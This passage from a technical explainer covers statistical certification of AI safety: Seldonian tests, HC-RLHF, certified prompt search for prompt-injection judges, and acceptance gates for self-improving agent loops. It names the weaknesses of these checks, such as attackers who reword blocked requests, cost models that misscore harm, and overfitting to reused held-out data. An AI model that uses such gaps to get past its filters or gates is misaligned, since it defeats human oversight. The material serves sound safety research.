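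Their algorithms divide D into two parts. Candidate selection uses the first part to find a solution that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test, which computes an upper bound on g from the second part. The algorithm returns the solution if the bound is at most zero and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Their earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains why the two parts must be separate. If the search could choose among all solutions using the same data from which the bounds are computed, the probability of a bad result could be as high as δ times the number of solutions.

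One experiment simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often proposed doses that made it more common. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. In another experiment, the algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05 points with about 95 per cent probability.

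An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also meets the definition. Thomas and colleagues reply that a sensible objective gives such an algorithm a low value, so designers have a reason to look for one that abstains less. Abstention also requires a fallback. Keeping the incumbent does not show that it is safe, and it may exceed the limit by more than the rejected candidate.

UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page on the framework, gives two reasons for an abstention. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting definitions of fairness, or may have supplied too little data for the confidence requested. These problems call for different responses, but both produce the same message, "No Solution Found".

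### Learn then Test

A developer often wants to test several candidates and keep the best one that passes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. They start with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks a request. For each setting j, the null hypothesis is that its risk R_j exceeds α. If the risk is an error rate, and the setting makes k_j errors on n held-out cases, a valid p-value is

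$$p_j = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k_j\big)$$

This is the probability that a system exactly at the limit would make so few errors. A small value is evidence that the setting is within the limit.

With N settings, the procedure must control the probability that even one bad setting passes. The Bonferroni correction does this by passing only settings with p_j ≤ δ/N. Each bad setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, so with probability at least 1 − δ every setting that passes is within the limit, even though all the tests use the same data. The developer may choose any of these settings, and may use the same data again to find the one that performs best. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, Learn then Test does not require a single threshold or a risk that only rises or only falls as the threshold moves, so developers can apply it to candidates with no natural order, such as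 prompts.

The Bonferroni correction becomes strict when N is large. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer ranks the settings before seeing the held-out data, then tests them in order at the full level δ until one fails. A bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. However, one early failure ends the procedure even if later settings would have passed. A filter's thresholds have an obvious order, from strictest to most lenient. The developer could rank prompts by their results on the training data.

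### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts for the test and trains on the rest. Training uses a reward model, a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but the constraint is deliberately pessimistic:

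$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{S}[C] \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{B}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{n}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term estimates the average cost, and Ŝ estimates the standard deviation of the cost. τ is the limit, B is the number of samples in a training step, and n is the number of prompts in the safety test. Each t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution for the corresponding sample size. The extra term adds a margin because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts, which makes the final version look safer on those prompts than it is. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

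For example, K is about 0.5 when B = 128, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, so training must push the average cost about half a standard deviation below the limit.

In the safety test, the trained model answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. With C̄ as their average cost and s as their standard deviation, HC-RLHF returns the model if

$$\bar{C} + t_{n}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le \tau$$

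and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ, so it matches the theorem only when τ is zero.) If 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.10. With a limit of zero, an average of −0.20 passes and an average of −0.05 fails. The margin that the test requires is only 0.02 standard deviations, much less than the half a standard deviation required in training, so a model that satisfies the training constraint should pass easily.

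The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, by the method's theorem. This is because such a model can pass only if the upper bound falls below its true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ.

This assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which may not hold when large costs are rare. As with candidate R in the earlier example, a small test may contain no high-cost answers, so a model over the limit can pass. A test of 4,000 answers would almost certainly include a cost that arises once in 100 answers, but would probably miss one that arises once in 10,000.

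Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on approximations of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality does not assume normality, but it requires known bounds on the cost and gives a wider margin. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin in the example above would be 0.68 instead of 0.10.

### Results for three models

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples, a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate data set. If the runs were independent, this result would barely support a failure rate below 10 per cent, since the 95 per cent upper bound for no failures in 30 is 9.5 per cent. But the runs drew on the same underlying data. They also do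 not show whether the safety test can reject a model that violates the limit, because training never produced one.

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. With one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits on average cost (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF met only the first three. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that single runs can't establish a failure rate, but the results suggest that the pessimistic constraint helps when the limit is strict.

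The pessimism did not make the models less useful, according to a GPT-4o-mini judge that compared answers to 100 prompts. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons against Safe RLHF and lost 30 with Llama3.2-3B, and won 57 and lost 29 with Qwen2.5-3B. On harmlessness, it won 46 and lost 29 with Llama3.2-3B, and won 49 and lost 33 with Qwen2.5-3B. The leads in harmlessness could be due to chance.

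### A guarantee about the cost model

HC-RLHF's safety test uses the same cost model that guided training, so its guarantee covers that model's average score, not the harm people would find in the answers. If training has led to harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the test also counts them as safe, however many prompts it uses.

The limit of zero is also hard to interpret in this method, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers in Safe RLHF. They trained the cost model only on comparisons of which answer was more harmful, so adding 5 to every cost would not change the training loss. They still count answers with costs above zero as harmful in their evaluation.

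The cost model is imperfect, and even with a perfect one the guarantee would apply only to an average. People can address both problems by labelling each held-out answer as a severe error or not, which turns the safety test into a count of severe errors.

### CPS

Jawad and colleagues use labelled examples in this way to improve a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads an input and replies with one word, BLOCK or ALLOW. Only the judge's prompt, q, changes. Let R(q) be the share of attacks that the judge misses and U(q) the share of benign inputs that it lets through. The aim is to maximise U(q) while keeping R(q) at or below α, which is the Neyman–Pearson form again.

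Many hosted models return a verdict without the underlying probability, so a developer can't make the judge stricter by moving a threshold and has to adjust the prompt instead.

Jawad and colleagues' first procedure, called CPS (Certified Prompt Search), works in four steps:

1. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, on each. This gives a fixed pool of N = 20 prompts.
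2. It runs the judge with every prompt on held-out attacks, counts the misses and computes an upper bound on each missed-attack rate.
3. It keeps the prompts whose upper bound is at most α.
4. Among these, it returns the prompt that lets through the most held-out benign inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it abstains.

The upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k misses in m attacks and a failure level β, it is the rate u that solves

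$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,u) \le k\big) = \beta$$

If the true rate were above u, the probability of k or fewer misses would be below β. Statistical software computes u as the 1 − β quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. The bound needs no normal approximation and is valid for any sample size. Since u is at most α exactly when the p-value from Learn then Test is at most β, the two tests are equivalent.

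CPS applies the Bonferroni correction by setting β to δ/20. The 20 bounds then all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so CPS can choose among the certified prompts without weakening the guarantee.

The full proposition also covers the benign pass rate. With 𝒞 as the certified prompts, q̂ as the one selected, b as the number of held-out benign inputs and δ_U as a second failure level,

$$\Pr\Big(R(\hat q) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ U(\hat q) \ge \max_{q\in\mathcal{C}} U(q) - \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta - \delta_U, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta_U)}{b}}$$

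An abstention counts as a success. The second half of this guarantee is much weaker than the first. With 897 benign inputs and δ_U = 0.1, ε is 0.12, so the chosen prompt's benign pass rate could be 12 percentage points below that of the best certified prompt. With 248 benign inputs, the gap could be 22 points. The comparison also covers only prompts that CPS generated, and a much better one may exist.

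In CPS, the test measures the judge's verdicts against labels that come from elsewhere. One of the data sets, BIPIA, consists of documents with and without inserted attacks. Another, on responses that leak confidential instructions, includes machine-generated attacks whose labels two annotators checked. Each attack the judge approves therefore counts as an error, however convincing the attack is. In HC-RLHF, by contrast, a learned judge that approves a harmful answer makes the average cost look better.

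CPS also handles the kind of failure that led to Wahi's deleted rubric being promoted. If the program can't read the judge's reply, it records ALLOW. A prompt that breaks the reply format therefore appears to miss every attack and fails certification.

### One certificate by hand

Suppose a developer wants a missed-attack rate of at most 1 per cent, with δ = 0.05, and the judge misses none of the m held-out attacks (k = 0). The equation for the Clopper–Pearson bound then becomes (1 − u)^m = β, which is the zero-failure test again. For a single prompt, β is 0.05 and 299 attacks are enough.

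For twenty prompts, β is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the bound falls below 1 per cent only with at least 597 attacks. This is double the requirement for one prompt, because the number of attacks grows with the logarithm of 1/β and 0.0025 is the square of 0.05. Testing 400 prompts would need 895 attacks. Testing more prompts therefore adds far fewer attacks than tightening the limit to 0.1 per cent, which would need about ten times as many for the same number of prompts.

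With fixed-sequence testing, 299 attacks would be enough to certify any prompt that missed none of them, provided that every earlier prompt in the sequence also passed.

### What CPS certified

Jawad and colleagues first tested CPS on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They used two data sets and two judges, with limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent and δ = 0.1. Each cell below gives the missed-attack rate and then the benign pass rate on a separate test set.

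| Judge and data set | Limit 10% | Limit 20% | Limit 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BIPIA | 6%, 84% | 12%, 86% | 25%, 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Deepset | none certified | 5%, 97% | 16%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BIPIA | none certified | none certified | 17%, 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Deepset | none certified | 9%, 99% | 15%, 100% |

CPS certified a prompt in eight of the twelve settings, and all eight prompts kept the missed-attack rate on the test set within the limit. It also certified prompts for two further tasks with a limit of 30 per cent, and both met that limit on the test set. The prompt for detecting responses that leak confidential instructions missed 21 per cent of violations and passed 78 per cent of benign responses. The prompt for detecting responses that disclose personal information missed 15 per cent of violations and passed 97 per cent of benign responses.

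GEPA alone optimises average accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, its prompt missed 33 per cent of attacks and passed 90 per cent of benign inputs. At a limit of 20 per cent, CPS reduced missed attacks to 12 per cent but also lowered the benign pass rate by 4 points.

Ten successes out of ten are not strong evidence for a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. If the cases were independent, a procedure with a failure rate of 20 per cent would achieve the same result about one time in nine. The cases were not independent, because all three limits used the same pool of prompts. The guarantee rests on the proof, and the experiments revealed no visible problems in applying it.

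Small samples explain some of the abstentions. Deepset had only 149 attacks for certification. At β = 0.005, a prompt meets a limit of 10 per cent only if it misses at most five of them, or 3.4 per cent, and even a prompt with no misses could not meet a limit below 3.5 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt that CPS selected at a limit of 20 per cent missed only 5 per cent of the test attacks. That prompt was also in the pool at a limit of 10 per cent, but CPS could not certify it. If the developer had placed it first in a fixed sequence, the prompt could have missed nine certification attacks and still passed.

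On BIPIA, the pool of prompts was a larger problem than the amount of test data. A prompt could miss up to 149 of the 903 certification attacks, or 16.5 per cent, and still be certified under a 20 per cent limit. With GPT-5.4-mini, all 20 prompts must have missed more than that. More test data would have raised the allowed miss rate by at most 3.5 points, whereas a better search might have found a safer prompt. CRISP, a second procedure from the same paper, uses certification results to guide the search and certified a prompt in all twelve settings.

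These limits are also high for a security filter. A certified judge at the strictest setting may still let through one attack in ten, and the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked request.

### What a certificate means

A certificate contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The risk limit α is the maximum risk allowed in the system's outputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss on one randomly drawn test case, so a limit of 1 per cent allows an average of one error in a hundred cases. The failure level δ is the maximum allowed probability that the procedure will accept a system over this limit because of the random draw of held-out data.

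With α = 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, if the developer repeated the procedure many times with fresh held-out data, at most 5 per cent of runs would accept a judge prompt that misses more than 1 per cent of attacks.

The limit α applies only to an average over cases, and δ is not a rate of unsafe outputs. Readers often conclude, wrongly, that any given output is safe with probability 1 − δ, or 95 per cent here. If 1 per cent of attacks use an unusual encoding, a judge that misses all of these and no others still meets the limit. CPS also runs its judge without random sampling, so under a fixed prompt the judge gives the same result every time it sees a given attack.

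The two probabilities combine into a single figure only for a fresh run of the whole procedure followed by a fresh attack. The chance that the run accepts a prompt that then misses the attack is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95 per cent.

A certificate also doesn't mean that the accepted system has a 95 per cent probability of being within the limit. Thomas and colleagues point out that a particular solution either satisfies the limit or doesn't, so there is no probability left once the solution is fixed. The share of certified systems that are over the limit depends on what the search usually produces. Suppose that a company tests 1,000 systems, each on its own 299 cases, and that 950 of them have error rates just over the 1 per cent limit. About 47 of these pass by luck. The other 50 have error rates of 0.5 per cent, and only about 11 of them pass. Roughly four in five certified systems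 are then over the limit, although each test had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a system that was over it. If the 950 bad systems had error rates of 2 per cent, only about two would pass, and about one in six certified systems would be over the limit.

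## Accepting one change after another

An improvement loop tests a candidate, keeps or discards it, and builds the next candidate from the result. A test that is reliable for a single candidate can fail in such a loop for two reasons. First, running more tests gives bad candidates more chances to pass by luck. Second, candidates built from earlier verdicts come to fit the held-out data, so that data then gives a biased measure of their quality.

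CPS handles the first problem with the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. A developer who runs an open-ended loop doesn't know that number in advance.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often useless changes pass in such a loop. Small Qwen2.5 language models solved school problems while a proposer suggested edits to their instructions, and the gate kept any edit that raised the score on a small, reused set of problems. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On separate problems, 72 to 100 per cent of these edits brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

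### Fitting the held-out data

The second problem requires little feedback. Suppose a developer has 100 held-out cases and 101 judges that block or allow at random. For each judge, the only feedback to the loop is whether the judge was right on more than half of the cases. The loop reverses the verdicts of the judges that were right on half or fewer, then combines all 101 by majority vote.

On average, the combined judge is right on about 79 of the 100 held-out cases but only half of new ones. By a standard test, the probability of getting 79 right by guessing is about two in a billion. That figure is correct for a judge chosen without reference to these cases, but the loop built this one from 101 answers about them.

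Fresh held-out data for every test would solve the problem, but labels are expensive. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative called the reusable holdout, in which the search never reads the held-out data and receives only restricted answers about it. Jawad and colleagues use Guess-and-Check, a later version by Rogers and colleagues, to rewrite the prompts of judges that screen out attacks.

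### Guess-and-Check

For each new prompt, Guess-and-Check returns an upper bound on the missed-attack rate in up to three steps:

1. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from the training attacks. If this exceeds the risk limit α, the prompt fails and the program does not consult the held-out data.
2. Otherwise it computes the same bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it returns the training bound.
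3. If the training bound is not higher, it returns the held-out miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus the margin from the training bound.

The second step reveals only that the held-out bound was lower than a number the search could already calculate. The third step reveals more, so it uses more of the permitted error.

Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and the first prompt misses 30 of 301 training attacks. With δ at 0.1, its training bound is 13.6 per cent. If it misses 90 of 903 held-out attacks, its held-out bound is about 12 per cent, so the program returns 13.6 per cent and the prompt qualifies. If it misses 150 of the 903, the held-out bound is 19 per cent and the check fails. Rounding then requires a training margin above 4.7 points, but the margin here is 3.6, so the program returns no bound and the search has to stop.

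The proof relies on the small number of possible answers. Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, each sequence of answers determines the next prompt. Before seeing any held-out attack, someone could therefore draw up a tree of every prompt the search might produce. The held-out data determine only which branch the search follows, so a union bound over the whole tree covers the adaptive search.

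After i checks, of which f have failed, the next bound uses the failure level

$$\beta = \frac{\delta\, w_i\, w_f}{\nu}, \qquad w_j \approx \frac{0.608}{(j+1)^2}, \qquad \nu = \binom{i}{f}\prod_{\ell=1}^{f} G_\ell$$

where G_ℓ is the number of grid values at the ℓ-th failure. The weights w sum to one, and ν allows for every history with the same numbers of checks and failures. The levels in the whole tree therefore add up to at most δ.

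With δ at 0.1, β is 0.037 at the first check and 0.0003 after ten successful checks. If one of the ten had failed on a grid of 21 values, β would be about 0.0000004. The margin widens roughly in proportion to the square root of log(1/β), so that one failure would make later margins about a third wider.

### CRISP

Jawad and colleagues built the CRISP search procedure around Guess-and-Check. Each round can produce two new prompts. One is a rewrite of the certified prompt that lets through the largest number of benign training inputs, and is meant to let through more. The other is a rewrite of the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and is meant to catch the ones it misses. The rewriting model receives the old prompt, its miss rate on the training data, the limit and a few training examples.

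CRISP uses the held-out benign inputs only at the end, to choose among the certified prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it certifies is within the limit, however many rounds it runs.

The procedure certified a prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, four more than CPS. Each cell gives the missed-attack rate and then the benign pass rate on a separate test set.

| Judge and data set | Limit 10% | Limit 20% | Limit 30% |
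|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BIPIA | 2%, 58% | 11%, 86% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Deepset | 2%, 83% | 13%, 95% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 1%, 78% | 14%, 85% | 18%, 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Deepset | 4%, 94% | 5%, 99% | 9%, 100% |

With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP's benign pass rate rose from 58 per cent at the 10 per cent limit to 86 per cent at the 20 per cent limit, and was no higher at 30 per cent. CRISP was not always better than CPS, which found a prompt that passed 84 per cent of benign inputs at the 10 per cent limit. Feedback therefore helps most when a fixed pool contains no prompt that can be certified.

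A few rounds were usually enough. In a longer run with GPT-5.4-mini on BIPIA at a 20 per cent limit, the initial prompt failed certification but the first rewrite passed, with a benign pass rate of 50 per cent. That rate rose to 83 per cent after ten rounds, and another thirty rounds did not change the selected prompt.

Jawad and colleagues also reran CRISP on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. With a limit of 20 per cent, it abstained once, and the other 49 prompts met the limit on test data. With a limit of 30 per cent, all 50 prompts met it. The divisions shared many examples, so they are not 50 independent trials. The average missed-attack rates were 9 and 15 per cent, about half the limits, so the bounds were conservative.

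### Two promises about a whole run

CRISP limits the chance that even one certified prompt is over the limit. A looser promise allows some mistakes but limits their share. Let R be the number of candidates that a loop accepts and V the number of false acceptances, meaning candidates that the gate should have refused. The two promises are

$$\Pr(V \ge 1) \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right] \le q$$

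Statisticians call the first quantity the family-wise error rate and the second the false discovery rate. The share V/R can't exceed 1 and is zero when V is zero, so a loop that meets the first guarantee also meets the second with q = δ. If every candidate is bad, the two rates are equal, because any acceptance makes the share 1.

The two promises differ when many candidates are good. If a loop accepts twenty changes and one is bad, it has broken the first promise, but only 5 per cent of the accepted changes are bad. The second promise therefore allows a more lenient gate when real improvements are common.

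However, q limits an average over runs. A loop satisfies q = 0.30 even if it accepts only bad changes in 30 per cent of runs and only good ones in the rest. The first promise suits severe errors, where one false acceptance may do serious damage. The second suits ordinary quality, provided developers can reverse a bad change later.

### The betting account

Both promises need a test for each candidate, preferably one that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because a developer who checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result gives a bad candidate many chances to pass.

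E-values solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The developer runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases. Let x be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one case, between −1 and 1. An account starts at 1, and after each case the program multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda x, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

where λ is the fraction of the account placed on the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, x averages zero or less, so the account has no tendency to grow. An e-value is any non-negative statistic with an expected value of at most 1 when the candidate is not better, and the account's balance is one.

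The gate accepts the candidate if the account reaches 1/δ. A candidate with no real advantage ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose it does so with probability P, and that the betting stops at that point. The expected final balance is then at least P/δ, but it can't exceed the starting balance of 1, because no rule for when to stop makes an unfavourable game profitable. The developer can therefore check the account after every case and stop at any time.

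PACE uses the simplest version. ZayxShawn ignores cases where both versions are right or both are wrong, and bets half of the account on each remaining case. A win multiplies the account by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. With δ at 0.05, the account must reach 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. At this bet size, the account tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the cases on which the two versions differ, so a candidate with a smaller but real advantage will often fail.

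In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave the model a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so each run contained one large improvement among many useless edits. Over five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE accepted only the real improvement each time and raised accuracy by 74 points. The simple rule, which kept any edit that scored higher, accepted three edits per run, 30 per cent of them useless or harmful. It raised accuracy by 54 points, though the gain varied widely between runs. A paired test with a fixed sample size also made no false acceptances. Unlike that test, the betting account could stop early, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model PACE needed 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

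With a weaker harmful instruction, the smaller model could gain only about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of these with no false acceptances. The simple rule gained all 18, but 17 per cent of the edits it accepted were false acceptances.

PACE provides neither of the two guarantees for a whole run. It limits the chance of accepting each bad candidate to 5 per cent, so among 40 bad candidates the expected number of false acceptances can be as high as two. Even that limit holds only if each bet is fair given everything already observed in the loop. If earlier results on the same cases shaped the candidate, the bet may favour it. ZayxShawn treats the fairness of the bets as a question for experiment and does not claim to have proved it.

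### Statistical Gödel Machines

Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) make the first promise by dividing δ among the tests. Before the k-th test, the loop sets aside a share δ_k, and the shares may never add up to more than δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most δ. The proof is a union bound:

$$\Pr(V \ge 1) \ \le\ \sum_k \Pr(\text{false acceptance at test } k) \ \le\ \sum_k \delta_k \ \le\ \delta$$

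The second step requires each test to be valid given the full history before it. The tests need not be independent, so candidates may depend on earlier results. If the measure of quality stays the same throughout, the theorem also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the incumbent's true quality never falls, though it need not rise.

An open-ended loop needs shares that sum to δ over any number of tests. One suitable rule is

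$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

The error levels sum to δ because each subtracted term cancels the next added one. With δ at 0.05, the level is 0.025 for the first test, about 0.0083 for the second and about 0.00045 for the tenth. To pass the tenth test, a betting account must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row at PACE's stakes, compared with 8 for a single test at 0.05. For a severe-error limit of 1 per cent, the zero-failure test would need 766 clean cases at the tenth test, compared with 299 for a single test at 0.05.

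Failed tests use up their shares too, and the record of used shares belongs in the protected verification layer. If the developer knows that the loop will run at most 40 tests, giving each one an equal share of 0.00125 is simpler. The rule above gives a larger share only to the first five tests.

Reusing data can violate the requirement that each test be valid. Wu and colleagues show that a loop can validly draw a new random sample from the same fixed pool for every test, even if the proposer has seen earlier results from that pool, but the certificate then covers only average performance on the pool. In the example of the 101 random judges, such a test would correctly certify that the combined judge beats guessing on those 100 cases, though the judge does no better than guessing on new ones. Guess-and-Check, by contrast, gives a guarantee about new cases.

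### Zero effect and harm

Wu and colleagues tested these rules on a problem where they could calculate every true effect. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions using between 8 and 64 intervals, and its quality was the share of functions with an error below a set tolerance. Each proposal changed the number of intervals. They first screened each proposal on eight sampled comparisons, and those that looked better could go on to a betting test with up to 1,024 more.

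The results cover 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each tolerance. Each cell gives the share of trajectories with at least one non-improving change, the final quality and the average number of comparisons.

| Policy | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5%, 75.8%, 320 | 0%, 61.0%, 320 |
| Each test at 5% | 0%, 77.7%, 2,634 | 0%, 61.0%, 859 |
| SGM | 0%, 77.7%, 2,848 | 0%, 61.0%, 1,021 |
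| Reject everything | 0%, 47.2%, 0 | 0%, 33.3%, 0 |

A fifth policy, standard error-spending with the same shares, is the same rule as SGM, so its results were identical. At the looser tolerance, confirmation eliminated the false acceptances seen with screening alone and raised final quality by almost two points, but used about nine times the resources. At the stricter tolerance, it used more resources and had no other effect. Dividing δ over the run did not improve on testing each candidate at 5 per cent at either tolerance.

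Under the first promise, a change with no effect is an error, just like a harmful one. At the looser tolerance the distinction made no difference, because every trajectory with a false acceptance under screening alone included a change that lowered quality. The distinction did matter in a second experiment, which used simulated gains and losses. Testing each candidate at 5 per cent let through a non-improving change in 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of trajectories, depending on the setting, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent for SGM. Nearly all of these changes had no effect. Testing at 5 per cent let through a harmful change in at most one trajectory out of 2,000, and SGM let through none.

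SGM achieved this small reduction in harm but missed some improvements. When the largest available gains were 0.25 on the simulated scale, its final quality was 1.25, compared with 1.30 for testing at 5 per cent. When the largest gains were 0.10, its final quality was 0.03, compared with 0.12. The betting test had a 28.7 per cent chance of accepting a change with a gain of 0.10 at a level of 0.05, but only a 4.6 per cent chance at the tenth test's level. A better test could have raised that chance, but no valid test with the same 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6 per cent at that level.

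Each test's share of the error budget eventually becomes so small that the loop may stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that when each test uses a limited number of win-or-lose observations, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. Their bound is far too large to predict when acceptances would end. Starting a new budget would let the gate accept changes again, but the original guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

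They also tested the method on two proposed changes to an image classifier. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 points on the confirmation images and passed. The second, trained from the accepted version, had scored 0.4 points higher during development. On the confirmation sample, it correctly classified 401 images that the accepted version got wrong, but got 405 wrong that the accepted version got right, so the gate kept the accepted version. Two tests can show that the procedure works in practice but are too few to measure its error rate.

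SEA (Sengupta, July 2026) places a fixed error budget and tests that permit early stopping inside a wider agent architecture. One of its controllers reuses the spending method from SGM. According to Wu and colleagues, SEA does not prove that the complete loop is safe, because accepted changes can alter the data that later tests use.

### TRUST

TRUST provides the second guarantee, which lets a loop use less strict tests as it accepts more changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) defines the false evolution rate as the expected share of accepted updates that lower quality by ε or more. TRUST aims to keep this rate at or below q.

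The remaining budget B starts at q. In round t, the gate spends a fraction ρ_t of it. With R_{t−1} as the number of updates accepted so far, the level of the test and the new budget are

$$\delta_t = \min\big\{\delta_{\max},\ \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1)\big\}, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - \frac{\delta_t}{R_{t-1}+1}$$

If q is 0.30 and the loop divides it evenly over 30 rounds, each round uses 0.01. Before the first acceptance, the test level is also 0.01. After four acceptances, the same 0.01 allows a test level of 0.05, unless the cap δ_max is lower. SGM's tenth test has a level of 0.00045 regardless of earlier results.

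Later tests use less of the budget when more changes have already been accepted, because a new mistake is then a smaller share of all acceptances. A false acceptance in round t adds at most 1/(R_{t−1} + 1) to the final share of false acceptances, and it happens with probability at most δ_t. Its expected contribution is therefore at most the amount of the budget that round t uses, and these amounts sum to at most q.

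A language model reads each proposed update and the history, and can raise or lower how much of the budget that round uses. The gate fixes the test level before it receives any validation result, so poor advice can waste budget but can't break the bound. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9 per cent with this advice and 43.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

TRUST also reuses its validation cases. It compares the average difference in score with −ε + ζa instead of −ε, where ζ is the probability that the next case has appeared in an earlier round and a is an allowance for the bias from reuse. An update therefore needs more evidence as the loop uses more cases.

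The guarantee assumes that this allowance is large enough. In the main experiments, ε was 10 points and a was 2 points, so an update that truly lowers the score by 10 points or more is assumed to lower it by at least 8 on the reused cases. The bias in the example of the 101 random judges was much larger than this allowance, at 29 points. Gao and colleagues give no way to determine the right allowance from the data, so TRUST protects against reuse less strongly than Guess-and-Check, which limits the information the search receives. On one benchmark, 23.3 per cent of accepted updates brought no improvement when there was no allowance, and none did with an allowance of 6 points. The final gain was highest with an allowance of 2 points.

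### TRUST, SGM and PACE compared

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on agents that rewrote their own reasoning steps, memory and workflows. They tested two language models on two question-answering benchmarks (HotpotQA and DROP) and one programming benchmark (APPS), which made six settings. Each setting had five runs of 30 rounds. The table gives averages over the settings.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that did not improve | Improving updates accepted | Largest fall during a run, in points |
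|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior accepted updates from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent and had the highest average gain, 24.84 points. Its 1.2-point lead over the simplest gate is within the variation between runs. Its 2.4-point lead over PACE is less likely to be due to chance. The simplest gate scored highest in two of the six settings. It accepted far more of the real improvements, but also enough harmful updates to lose part of its gains.

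The 2.78 per cent figure counts every accepted update that failed to raise the score on 300 test examples. The theorem limits a different quantity, the false evolution rate, which counts only losses of 10 points or more, and it permits an expected share of 30 per cent. The reported averages and standard errors imply that all the inferior updates came from two of the 30 runs. Half of the accepted updates were inferior in one of these runs, and a third in the other. The second promise, as defined, allows individual runs to be bad if the average is low.

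SGM did poorly partly because its gates required proof of an improvement, while TRUST only had to rule out a loss of 10 points. The tests chosen for SGM also need a lot of data. With a budget of 0.05 and all 200 validation cases, a Hoeffding test would accept the first candidate only if its measured gain exceeded 19 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how SGM would do with the betting tests that Wu and colleagues used.

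### Gradual decline

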